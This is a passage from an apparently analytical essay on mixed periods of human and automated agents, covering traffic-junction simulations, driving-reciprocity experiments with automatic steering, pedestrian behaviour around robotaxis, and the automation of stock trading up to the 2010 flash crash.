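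The manager must therefore detect where the human drivers are. A camera, a radar or a wire loop in the road counts the vehicles approaching in each lane, and the manager compares that count with the number of cars in the lane that have requested a booking. If there are four vehicles and three requests, it treats one of the vehicles as human-driven. If a radio message is lost, the manager treats an automated car as human-driven, which can only make it too cautious. A sensor that failed to detect a motorcycle would be much more dangerous, because the lane would appear empty. Human drivers would also have to stay in their lane near the junction, which they don't always do.

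In the simulations, automated cars had shorter delays even when they were only 1 percent of traffic, but congestion at the junction as a whole didn't improve noticeably until their share passed 10 percent. Even then, the rules about turning mattered more. The table shows how many vehicles crossed in a simulated hour of heavy traffic, with 600 arriving in each lane.

| Machine share | One direction per lane | Flexible lanes for everyone | One direction per lane for people, any direction for machines |
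|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,989 | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 | 5,804 |

Letting some lanes serve more than one direction raised the flow by 25 percent with no automated cars, while automating half the traffic raised it by at most 16 percent. A city that wants shorter queues could start by changing its lane markings.

The arrangement in the last column gives automated cars the shortest delays in most conditions, so Sharon and Stone suggest it for places that want to encourage people to buy such cars. Human drivers have fewer lanes to choose from and, in medium and heavy traffic, wait longer than under the flexible arrangement. This is close to the tolls that R Street proposed for human-driven cars, except that drivers would lose time instead of money and might never notice that the delay was imposed on purpose.

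Part of the apparent need for a flag day came from the original booking rule, which could be changed. Under that rule, an engineer could reasonably conclude that junction bookings are useless until nearly every car is automated, and that the government should get there quickly. But once the junction can detect an empty lane, bookings become useful to the first owners of automated cars, even if the cars, drivers and lights stay the same.

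### The blue phase

Another way to mix human drivers and automated cars at a junction is to give them separate turns. *Blue Phase* (Rey and Levin, 2018) proposed adding a signal phase during which only automated cars may cross. These cars approach in their own lanes, and a computer coordinates their paths through the junction without lights. Human drivers cross during the ordinary green phase. Every ten seconds, the system picks whichever phase would relieve the queues more at each junction.

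Rey and Levin simulated a grid of 25 junctions, with one lane for automated cars and one for human-driven cars on each road. They compared it with the same roads when all cars could use both lanes and obeyed ordinary signals. When fewer than 50 percent of cars were automated, the blue phase increased total travel time, because the automated lane was partly empty while human drivers queued beside it. At the heaviest demand, the blue phase cut total travel time in half when 70 percent of cars were automated. From 80 percent upward the benefit shrank because the human lane was underused.

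With this design, a partly automated road can work better than either extreme, and the losses come at the start of the transition. Both results follow from keeping the road split in half throughout. A city could avoid the early losses by keeping both lanes open to everyone until about 60 percent of cars are automated, then reserving lanes on a set date.

The size of the gain is less certain. Rey and Levin assumed that every green phase loses two of its ten seconds while drivers start moving and the junction clears, but that a blue phase loses none. When they made automated cars leave 50 percent more space where their paths cross, those cars had longer journeys than human drivers if at least 70 percent of cars were automated.

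### Drivers who undo the gain

In the simulations discussed so far, human drivers keep to their routes and mostly stay in their lanes. Real drivers change their behavior in response to improvements, and those changes can cancel the improvements.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analysed a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together, so cars joining and leaving must cross paths. A car going straight on can stay in the outer lane, among the merging cars, or move to the inner lane. Human drivers choose the lane that is quicker for them, while automated cars choose the one that reduces total delay.

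Suppose 100 cars are going straight on. With only human drivers, 60 stay in the outer lane and 40 move over, because both choices then take equally long. The total delay would be lower if more of them moved over. If 30 of the cars are automated and their operator tells them all to move over, the outer lane briefly becomes quicker. Some human drivers then go back to it until the split is 60 to 40 again, and the total delay is unchanged. The operator can get more than 40 cars to move over only if it has more than 40 automated cars, because human drivers can't offset that many even if they all stay in the outer lane.

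Wang and colleagues proved that as the share of automated cars grows, total delay in such a model never rises, but falls in steps separated by flat stretches. In one of their examples, delay didn't fall until 65 to 70 percent of cars were automated. With several types of driver and automated car, it began to fall near 75 percent. If the share on such a road were still just below that level after years of observation, a city might wrongly conclude that automated cars don't reduce delay.

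When drivers can also change their route, an improvement may make everyone's journey longer. Traffic theorists call this Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 cars cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The cars split evenly, and the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A shortcut joins the two narrow roads, but it takes 25 minutes, so using it saves nothing.

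Now automated cars and junction bookings cut the shortcut's travel time to 15 minutes. Drivers switch to it until 2,000 of them use it and each narrow road carries 3,000 cars. The shortcut route then takes 30 + 15 + 30 = 75 minutes, and so do the other two routes. Every car moves at least as efficiently as before, but every trip takes ten minutes longer because each driver who takes the shortcut uses both narrow roads and slows down everyone else on them.

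Extra trips could have a similar effect. The half-automated lane in the headway example can carry 20 percent more cars, but traffic might grow by 25 percent if people travel further because they can read on the way and empty taxis drive to their next passengers. The queue would then be longer than before. Simulations with a fixed number of trips leave this out, so a partly automated road in a real city could work worse than either extreme even where the simulations show that it doesn't.

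### The supposed threshold at 60 percent

In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) simulated one four-way junction with 12 lanes, where a learning program set the signals. They ran the simulation 20 times at each of six shares of automated vehicles and reported that gains level off at about 60 percent automation, with an unstable stage around 40 percent. A reader might take this as confirming the trouble that Changing Lanes predicts.

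The results don't support a threshold in the share of automated cars. The best overall score, which combined delay, fairness and safety, was −342 at 60 percent automated cars, but the score with none was −344. Scores at the same share typically varied by 200 or more from run to run, so a difference of 2 is too small to be meaningful. The poor score at 40 percent, −472, is also within that variation. Delay was lowest at 20 percent, and throughput stayed within about 2 percent of its starting level at every share. The paper also reports that delay fell by 65.9 percent between no automation and full automation, but its table shows a fall of about 2 percent.

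Sekar and Nezamoddini measured safety separately, which few of the other simulations do, by recording red-light violations, near-collisions and hard braking. Violations averaged 5,540 with no automated cars, 4,817 with 40 percent automated cars and 5,417 with full automation. If those differences were real, the junction would be safest of the three at 40 percent, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

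### Efficiency, safety and simulated people

A road can become more efficient and less safe at the same time. At 108 km/h, a headway of 0.6 seconds leaves roughly 13 metres between cars. People generally take 0.7 to 2 seconds to react, so a human driver who cut into such a line, or took over from the computer, would have almost no margin. The lane reaches 6,000 cars an hour only if the radio link works and everyone stays in the system. The long gaps that Lyu and colleagues found at low speed reduce capacity, but they may well prevent crashes.

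Waymo's crash record can't show what happens to safety at higher machine shares, because its cars were such a small part of the traffic.

The simulations reach those shares, but their human drivers are very simple. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, reviewed the tools and found that popular simulators mostly use fixed rules or replay recorded trips. Such models reproduce overall traffic flow fairly well, but not how much individuals differ or how people adapt to what they encounter.

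Changing Lanes expects problems when human drivers wave at a robotaxi, give up waiting for it to move or learn to push in front of it. The simulated drivers in the flow studies do none of these things. Those studies can test whether following distances or signals make a partly automated road work worse than either extreme, but they can't show whether confusion does, because their simulated drivers can't be confused.

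A city could test this as its share of automated vehicles grows. It would have to measure journey times and crashes for everyone, including people who never ride in robotaxis, and compare similar districts with different shares, such as 5, 15 and 30 percent. It would also have to watch how human drivers treat each other, since a habit such as letting someone merge could fade long before traffic slows.

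## What machines do to the habits people rely on with each other

A driver who lets someone merge loses a second or two, and does it partly because other drivers do the same. This is reciprocity, in which people take turns giving way and both gain over repeated meetings. Supporters of gradual entry want machines to fit in with such habits. Their plan assumes the habits will last, but machines could weaken them even if every machine drives well.

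### A game of chicken with robot cars

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory game. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) paired up 300 people in the United States. Each pair played ten rounds, driving two palm-sized robot cars toward each other along a single lane from their browsers at home, where they watched through cameras on the cars. In each round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end. A driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got nothing. A car that left the lane to let the other pass slowed by 75 percent.

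Suppose a driver gains *b* by staying on the road the whole way and loses *c* by swerving off it. Some of the cars could also swerve automatically at the last moment, in which case the driver loses *c*\*. The table uses *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *c*\* = 3.

| Your choice | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, driving by hand | 0 (crash) | *b* = 10 |
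| Go straight, with automatic steering | *b* − *c*\* = 7 | *b* = 10 |
| Swerve | *b* − *c* = 6 | *b* − *c* = 6 |

When both people drive by hand, they are playing the game of chicken. Each driver can go straight or swerve, and should do the opposite of what the other will do. Over many rounds, the pair does best by taking turns going straight, which gives each driver an average payoff of 8, compared with 6 if both always swerve.

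Automatic steering prevents the crash. Going straight is now better than swerving whatever the other driver does. It scores 7 instead of 6 if the other driver goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the other driver swerves. If both drivers reason this way, each gets 7, although taking turns would have given them 8 on average.

Shirado and colleagues call this new game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The name fits only if cooperating means taking turns, since two drivers who both swerve by hand get just 6. Taking turns is also better only if *c*\* is more than half of *c*. If the automatic swerve cost 1 instead of 3, two drivers who never gave way would get 9 each, more than they would earn by taking turns.

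### What the drivers did

The main experiment had eight versions with 15 pairs in each. The cars had no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering or both, and the drivers in half the pairs could send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. The table shows the share of rounds in which one driver gave way to the other, and the share that were part of a run of turn-taking.

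| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking stopped the car once, at a fixed distance from the other car, and left the driver to decide what to do next. The pause gave drivers time to notice that the other driver was giving way. With automatic steering, drivers approached faster, and about 97 percent of the time they had not swerved by the time a warning sounded. Even when one driver moved over early, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. The cars also passed too quickly for drivers to communicate much. Drivers sent a message 42.3 percent of the time when driving by hand and 15.3 percent with automatic steering, and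 many of those messages arrived after the cars had passed.

The percentages come from small groups. Pairs took turns in 37 of 150 rounds (24.7 percent), and as few as four of the 15 pairs could have produced all 37. Still, none of the 30 pairs with automatic steering took turns, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

The version with both systems helps explain why turn-taking disappeared. These cars stopped, and if the driver kept going they slowed down sharply before swerving. The automatic swerve therefore left drivers worse off than swerving by hand, which made taking turns worthwhile again. Drivers went back to giving way, but messages no longer led them to take turns. The payoffs alone can't account for this. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a machine handles the danger of a crash, drivers stop thinking of the road as a problem they share.

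They also report that drivers acted purely in their own interest 79.3 percent of the time with automatic steering, compared with 13.6 percent when steering by hand. The measure gives drivers no credit for a swerve that the machine made, so this difference may not reflect a change of character. Without messages, drivers left the swerve to the machine 88.3 percent of the time and counted as purely self-interested 88.0 percent of the time. With messages, the figures were 71.0 and 70.7 percent. The measure is therefore close to a count of how often people used the system.

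Automatic steering did not reduce drivers' earnings. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for those who steered by hand. They also earned more than the drivers who had taken turns. Automatic steering reduced crashes as well. Shirado and colleagues had predicted that pairs with automatic steering would do worse together, but on this small road they did better.

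People still have reason to miss the habit. They valued it for itself, since drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, however much they earned. More practically, people will still need the habit wherever the machine can't help, such as on a narrow lane with an older car coming the other way.

### After the machine is switched off

Losing the habit would matter less if it came back as soon as the machine was gone. Shirado and colleagues tested whether it does with 60 of the 300 people, all of whom could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove by hand for five rounds and then received automatic steering. They adapted quickly, giving way less, driving faster and sending fewer messages.

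The other 15 pairs started with automatic steering and lost it after the fifth round. Both drivers knew it was gone. Over the remaining five rounds, they didn't give way significantly more often than would be expected with the steering still on, and their driving and messaging didn't change much either.

This result is the most worrying for supporters of gradual entry, who count on being able to withdraw a machine that turns out badly, but it is also the least certain. With 15 pairs and five rounds, the test could easily have missed a moderate recovery. The pairs had also never taken turns with each other, so the result shows that a habit was slow to form after automation, not that an old one failed to return. On real roads, people would drive by hand for years, then with the machine, then by hand again, a sequence that none of the pairs went through.

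In a follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 people in 120 pairs behaved differently with real robot cars than with virtual ones. When people drove by hand and could send messages, they took turns in 24.7 percent of rounds with real cars and 17.3 percent with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version. One driver with automatic steering explained, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while a driver without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

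The results for real cars are nearly the same as those from 2023, including the 24.7 percent figure, and much of the team is the same, so it is safer to count only the results for virtual cars as new evidence. Those results show that the effect doesn't depend on the particular robots, but no other laboratory has yet tested it on different people with a different task.

### Groups in which cooperation held up

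Other experiments found little or no harm. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one computer-controlled player in each group. In every round, each player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Players got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in, so each earned most by keeping everything, but if all four gave everything, each would end up with 150.

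The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. Among the 236 people in the final sample, the label made no detectable difference to contributions. Average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 over ten rounds under either label. The estimated gap between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 5. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round. The label also did not affect how willing they were to cooperate with a group member in a separate game afterwards.

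This is good evidence that the word "AI" doesn't by itself put people off cooperating. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a machine joins a group, because every group included a machine, so there was no group of four people to compare with. Players also saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell whether the machine had given everything or nothing, whereas on a street everyone can see which car is blocking the junction.

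People were also in the majority in Mutzner and colleagues' groups, which they suggest may have protected cooperation. They point to another experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. If they are right, a habit could hold up while a quarter of the participants are machines but weaken as their share grows, and an early trial would not reveal this.

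Machines can also make people more cooperative. The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) describes experiments, led by Celso de Melo, in which 1,225 volunteers chose between their own interest and the group's. They cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they made each decision as it came up. The researchers had expected the opposite. They think people who plan ahead pay less attention to the small immediate reward for being selfish. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the effect remained when people could reprogram their cars partway through, and people adjusted their programs to how others had treated them.

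*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also found that groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss succeeded more often when people let an artificial agent play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, which most resemble a mixed period. People also underestimated how much the agents would contribute.

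These results are compatible with the driving experiment. The volunteers in de Melo's study decided how their cars would treat other people, and deciding in advance seems to have made them more considerate. In Shirado's game, drivers could still swerve by hand but usually left the decision to the steering system. Robotaxi passengers are closer to Shirado's drivers, since they don't program the car. The company that programs it may also be less generous than a study volunteer.

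Some machines can reciprocate. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S#, a program that learns to cooperate over repeated games, including chicken. It chooses among a set of strategies and can send messages about its intentions. In the final study, 66 people played against each other or the program without knowing which. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled when players could exchange messages, both between two people and between a person and the program. Two copies of the program cooperated more than two people did, mainly because people sometimes broke their promises or abandoned an arrangement that was working.

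The program's identity was hidden, but people can see that a robotaxi is a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage once the researchers revealed that they were bots. They conclude from their review that AI doesn't consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. Two of the three also worked on the group experiment, but the mixed results they review come from many laboratories.

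### Cars that always give way

Even if people keep their habits with each other, they may not extend them to machines. In the payoff table, a driver who is certain that the other car will swerve gets 10 by going straight and 6 by swerving, and so has no reason to take turns with a car that always yields. This could easily happen when only one of the two cars steers itself, a case that Shirado's experiments did not include.

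Pedestrians often wait at the kerb because a driver might not stop. If a car is certain to stop, they can step out whenever they like, and on a busy street the car might hardly move.

Laboratory studies give some support to this fear. According to Yasseri and colleagues, people often cooperate less with machines than with other people, are more willing to exploit them and feel less guilty about it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,198 people, in which participants reciprocated much more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings. People might therefore treat a robotaxi with a visible passenger better than an empty one, though the experiment did not involve driving.

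*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played games with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents that could talk to them. People cooperated with the fair agents as much as they do with each other, even though those agents occasionally broke a promise. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, and also with the cooperative ones.

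*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of people and machines dividing money. One side proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Machines that rejected unfair offers spread fairness more effectively than machines that always made generous ones. But when people in the model almost always copied whoever earned most, spreading fairness took about 58 strict machines alongside 100 people in the receiving role. A robotaxi maker would also struggle to apply this result directly, because a car can't refuse to brake as a way of punishing a rude pedestrian.

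Evidence from actual traffic is mixed. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars were too cautious and that other vehicles cut in front of them. One said that a car "keeps letting others go". The interviews show that the problem occurs, but not how often, or whether human drivers in the same city get cut off just as much.

Pedestrians' survey answers about automated cars don't match their behaviour in tests. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how people cross in front of automated trucks, summarises earlier work on both. In an Australian online survey, 493 people said they were more willing to risk crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. In a virtual-reality test in Versailles, 60 people hesitated more in front of automated cars and took longer to cross. But when an automated car stopped for them in the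 near lane, they accepted shorter gaps in front of human-driven cars in the far lane, so an automated car that gives way to pedestrians can put them at greater risk from other drivers.

*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) also found hesitation in recordings of cars turning left across pedestrians' paths. It identified nine cases with automated cars and 14 with human drivers, although the data included relatively few automated cars. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which may have signaled to pedestrians that it was safe to cross.

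*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that the pedestrian was the one to give way in 46 percent of dangerous encounters with automated cars, compared with 37 percent of those with human-driven cars. This appears to be stronger evidence against the idea that pedestrians exploit automated cars. The paper interprets the difference as caution towards an unfamiliar machine.

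The breakdown by speed weakens that interpretation. When the vehicle was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly, pedestrians gave way to 73.6 percent of automated cars and 77.5 percent of human-driven ones. When the pedestrian was moving faster than the vehicle, the vehicle gave way about 97 percent of the time, whether it was automated or human-driven. People were not noticeably more careful with automated cars in either situation, so the difference in the totals may come from how often each kind of encounter occurred.

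Even real caution might not last, because people who don't know what a car will do have a good reason to wait, and they lose that reason as they learn that it always stops. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), a controlled test with a physical vehicle, a version of the chicken game could explain how pedestrians behaved. If people do weigh the risk this way, they will probably become bolder with experience. Studying pedestrians who have lived with robotaxis for several years would help test this.

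Complaints about other drivers cutting in front of robotaxis are more common than complaints about pedestrians, and the evidence so far doesn't show pedestrians bringing the cars to a standstill. Companies can respond to these drivers without threatening anyone by having the cars take their turn at four-way stops and keep their place in queues, while still braking for anyone in their path. Waymo has already made its taxis more assertive in San Francisco. Cars that take their fair turn seem more likely to preserve turn-taking than cars that always yield, because people would have something to gain by giving way in return.

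### The order and speed of introduction

The driving experiment suggests that which tasks machines take over can matter more than how many machines there are. Drivers gave way more often with automatic braking, which left the decision to them, but almost stopped giving way with automatic steering, which let them leave it to the machine. A cautious regulator could therefore welcome systems that give people more time to deal with each other, and ask for tests of how a system affects turn-taking before approving any that make it unnecessary.

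Automatic steering reduced crashes in the experiment, and on real roads a crash does far more harm than a missed courtesy, so protecting good manners isn't a good reason to hold it back. Making the automatic swerve slow and disadvantageous isn't a good compromise either, because the drivers with both systems took longer to reach the end of the road and still rarely took turns. It would be better to find out whether a system can avoid the crash while leaving people room to settle who gives way earlier on.

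Introducing the machines gradually helps preserve these habits but doesn't guarantee it. The pairs who received automatic steering halfway through changed within five rounds, so a habit can weaken quickly among the people who have the machine, even if they are few. But when few cars drive themselves, the other drivers still get plenty of practice with each other. If meetings are random, a human driver meets another human driver in 90 percent of encounters when a tenth of cars drive themselves, and in 50 percent when half do. A gradual introduction also gives a city time to notice that people have stopped letting each other in. Withdrawing the machines might not be enough to restore the habit, so the city would be wise to measure it before introducing them.

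A flag day wouldn't avoid the problem. It would make turn-taking between drivers unnecessary on roads where every car is automated, but people would still have to share pavements, cycle paths and the remaining ordinary roads. If the habit of taking turns carries over from one place to another, losing it on automated roads could weaken it in those places too.

Ten rounds can't show whether the result carries over to city streets. The whole session took about 18 minutes, and each driver faced the same partner throughout. In traffic, a driver who lets someone merge will probably never meet that person again, so if the favour is returned, it comes from a stranger. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom of letting an oncoming car turn left first when the light turns green. Customs like this depend on what thousands of drivers expect of each other, and they might be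 much harder to break than an arrangement between two strangers on the internet, but also harder to rebuild.

Yasseri and colleagues make a similar distinction between behaviour that persists after someone has dealt with a machine and a lasting change in a social norm. For a norm to change, people must expect the new behaviour from each other and reinforce it over many encounters. Studying that would take years, but part of the work could start now, since many new cars already have driver assistance. Researchers could record how often drivers let others merge before getting such a car, a year after getting it, and after going back to an older one.

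## What automated trading shows about long mixed periods

People and trading programs have shared financial markets for decades, so markets have the long record that roads lack. That record can be used to test whether a gradual entry stays gradual. A city that admits robotaxis a few at a time can track their number and stop adding more at any point. In markets, the machines also became faster, which mattered at least as much as their number.

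### Order books and floor traders

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell a share. Suppose the best buyers offer $10.00 a share for 300 shares and $9.99 for another 500, while the cheapest seller wants $10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread, the amount someone loses per share by buying and immediately selling again. A trader who immediately sells 400 shares gets $10.00 each for 300 and $9.99 each for the rest. If the book held fewer offers, the same sale would push the price down further. Traders call a market liquid when large orders barely move the price.

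Floor traders work in person. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a specialist ran the trading in each share, and floor brokers brought customers' orders to the specialist's post. The specialist could hold a call auction, gathering everyone's offers and then setting one price, which took up to 30 seconds.

*Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a study of the exchange from 2003 to 2012, describes a broker who told the specialist at the post about a large buy order before placing it. The specialist replied that things looked "a little heavy", because many others were also buying, so the broker could come back at a better time. Specialists also had a duty to keep trading when prices moved sharply. They sometimes abused their position, and in October 2003 the exchange fined five of the seven specialist firms $150 million.

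### How the New York Stock Exchange automated

The New York Stock Exchange began with a small change in early 2003, when it automated the announcement of the best current prices, which specialists had done by hand. It extended the change to its shares gradually. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* used this staging to separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market, and found that spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies. A staged introduction has an advantage over a flag day because the shares not yet switched show what would have happened without the change.

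A 2005 federal regulation linked the American exchanges and sent each order to the one with the best price. From 2007, the NYSE would have to respond to an incoming order within a second, which no human auction could do. During 2006 it therefore introduced the Hybrid Market, in which a computer matched orders while the specialists stayed at their posts.

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that after a stock exchange automated order execution, the time to carry out a market order fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Spreads widened, but prices became more accurate. Both effects can come from the same trades. If a dealer offers to sell a share at $10.02 and news makes it worth $10.10, a fast buyer can take the offer before the dealer changes it and gain eight cents. Dealers widen their spreads to cover such losses, while the fast buyer's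 trade moves the price toward its new value sooner. Automating price announcements had narrowed spreads on the same exchange three years earlier, so the effect of automation depends a lot on which task is automated.

The Hybrid Market worked badly for the specialists. The computer kept trading while they tried to hold an auction, so the offer they meant to match was often gone. "The order walks away from you," one of them told Beunza and Millo. The system was also slow for the machines. It took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while rival exchanges took about 10. The NYSE's share of trading fell from 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009, though cheap new electronic exchanges would have taken some of that business anyway.

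Trading programs had been joining the market for years without forcing the floor to change its habits. The floor had to change when a regulator imposed the one-second rule, which changed the convention for everyone on a set date. In this case, the regulator's decision ended a period of gradual entry with something close to a flag day.

In its second attempt, in November 2008, the exchange no longer had people and machines do the same job at the same time. The computer ran ordinary trading, and people took over for the opening and closing auctions and whenever a price moved past a fixed threshold. This resembles the blue phase at a road junction, which gives human drivers and automated cars separate turns. During the day, the specialists, now called designated market makers, traded through their own algorithms, and floor brokers did the same from handheld computers. According to exchange officials,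 the market makers' participation in trading more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, to 13 percent.

The exchange's share of trading stopped falling but didn't recover. In ordinary hours, brokers also stopped walking over to the market makers' posts to talk, though they could message each other from their handhelds.

### When machines become faster than people

A steady gain in speed can have a sudden effect. Suppose a person and a program want the same underpriced share, and the person needs one second to react. If the program's reaction time falls from 10 seconds to 5 and then to 2, the person still gets the share. Once it falls below one second, the program gets it every time. Real reaction times vary, so the change would be less sharp, but it could still come quickly after years when faster programs seemed to make no difference. A regulator who tracked only the proportion of traders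 that are programs would miss the change, because it can happen without new programs entering the market.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, argued that stock markets had already crossed such a line. They searched prices from 2006 to 2011 for moments when a share price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of them. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, too short for anyone to intervene.

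The sizes of the events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a regular pattern also found in slower price movements. When Johnson and colleagues included shorter events, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below these times the market passes abruptly from a mixed phase to one in which only machines trade. Other researchers call this the "robot phase transition".

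In their model, crowding causes the crashes. Each trader looks at the last *m* price movements and picks one of 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> strategies. If 100 traders look at nine movements, they have 1,024 strategies to choose from and rarely choose the same one. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they may look at only three movements, which leaves 16 strategies for the same 100 traders, and many of them buy or sell together. Quadrupling the number of traders roughly doubles the typical price swing in the uncrowded market but quadruples it in the crowded one.

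The model fits the data, but Johnson and colleagues didn't know who had made any of the trades. American market data don't label orders from algorithms, as *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* points out, although a German exchange introduced such a label. Johnson and colleagues therefore inferred the machine-only phase from timing. They also suggest a link with the 2008 financial crisis, because the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. This is weak evidence, because bank shares were unusually unstable in those years for other reasons.

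A later study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), offers a simpler explanation for the crashes. It applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares in each of 2014 and 2021, and counted 526 events in the first year and 1,461 in the second. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines, during a rush of buying that forced people who had bet against the share to buy it back. Without that day, the count still rose by 84 percent.

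Spreads typically widened before an event began, and the biggest price jumps tended to follow fairly little trading. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many of their standing orders. Henrichs and colleagues therefore attribute the events to thin order books. If the next offer to buy below $10.00 is at $9.90, an ordinary sale can lower the price by one percent, whether a person or a program sends it.

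People can't take part in a crash that is over in 25 milliseconds. But the evidence that machines trading with each other cause these crashes is much weaker, since an empty order book would produce many of them whether the traders were people or machines. *Radical Complexity*, a review of research on complex systems, supports the more reassuring view. It reports that fast trading has lowered spreads and, once researchers correct for technical faults, has not made large price jumps more frequent.

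### People against robots in the laboratory

Experimenters can record who trades with whom, which price data don't show. *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2012) reports that in the first contest between people and trading programs, held at IBM in 2001, the programs consistently made more money. Grossklags and Schmidt later found that people traded differently when they knew trading programs were present.

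*Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* describes an experiment that Cartlidge and Cliff ran in March 2012 to test the phase transition itself. They split 24 students into four groups of six, and each group traded alongside six robots in six ten-minute markets. Three of the people and three of the robots could only buy, and the rest could only sell. Every person had a robot counterpart that received identical orders to fill, so neither side had better opportunities.

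The researchers varied how long the robots waited between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. If traders had met at random, half of all trades would have been between two people or two robots. The table leaves out one market in which a student's screen crashed.

| Robots' cycle | Markets | Trades between two of the same kind | Robots' profit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 1.8% |
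| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 1.4% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 0.4% |

Only the fastest robots reliably pushed the share of trades made within each group, person with person or robot with robot, above half. Cartlidge and Cliff took this as tentative support for Johnson and colleagues, but they saw a gradual response where the price data had suggested an abrupt one. Even with the fastest robots, 41.5 percent of trades were between a person and a robot, so the market was far from splitting into separate human and robot markets. The largest single increase in within-group trading came between the ten-second and five-second robots, both slower than a person's reactions.

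The robots' labels also make their speeds look more different than they were, because every robot woke early when a new order or trade appeared. The 23 markets drew on only four groups of students. No trader could both buy and sell, so the ultrafast crashes could not occur. A laboratory market with 12 traders and new orders every four seconds may also give people more time than a real exchange does. Cartlidge and Cliff had reason to ask others to repeat the work, since they had just found a programming error that undermined two of their earlier studies.

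The price data and the experiment suggest that machines can gradually leave people behind without anyone scheduling the change. How abruptly this happens is still uncertain. It probably depends on how much of the trading is a race for the same offer, since an investor who posts a price and waits can still trade with a machine of any speed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known market failure of the mixed period involved both people and machines. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points during the day. According to Beunza and Millo's summary of the official investigation, a trader at a fund in Kansas set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a broad index of American shares. The algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

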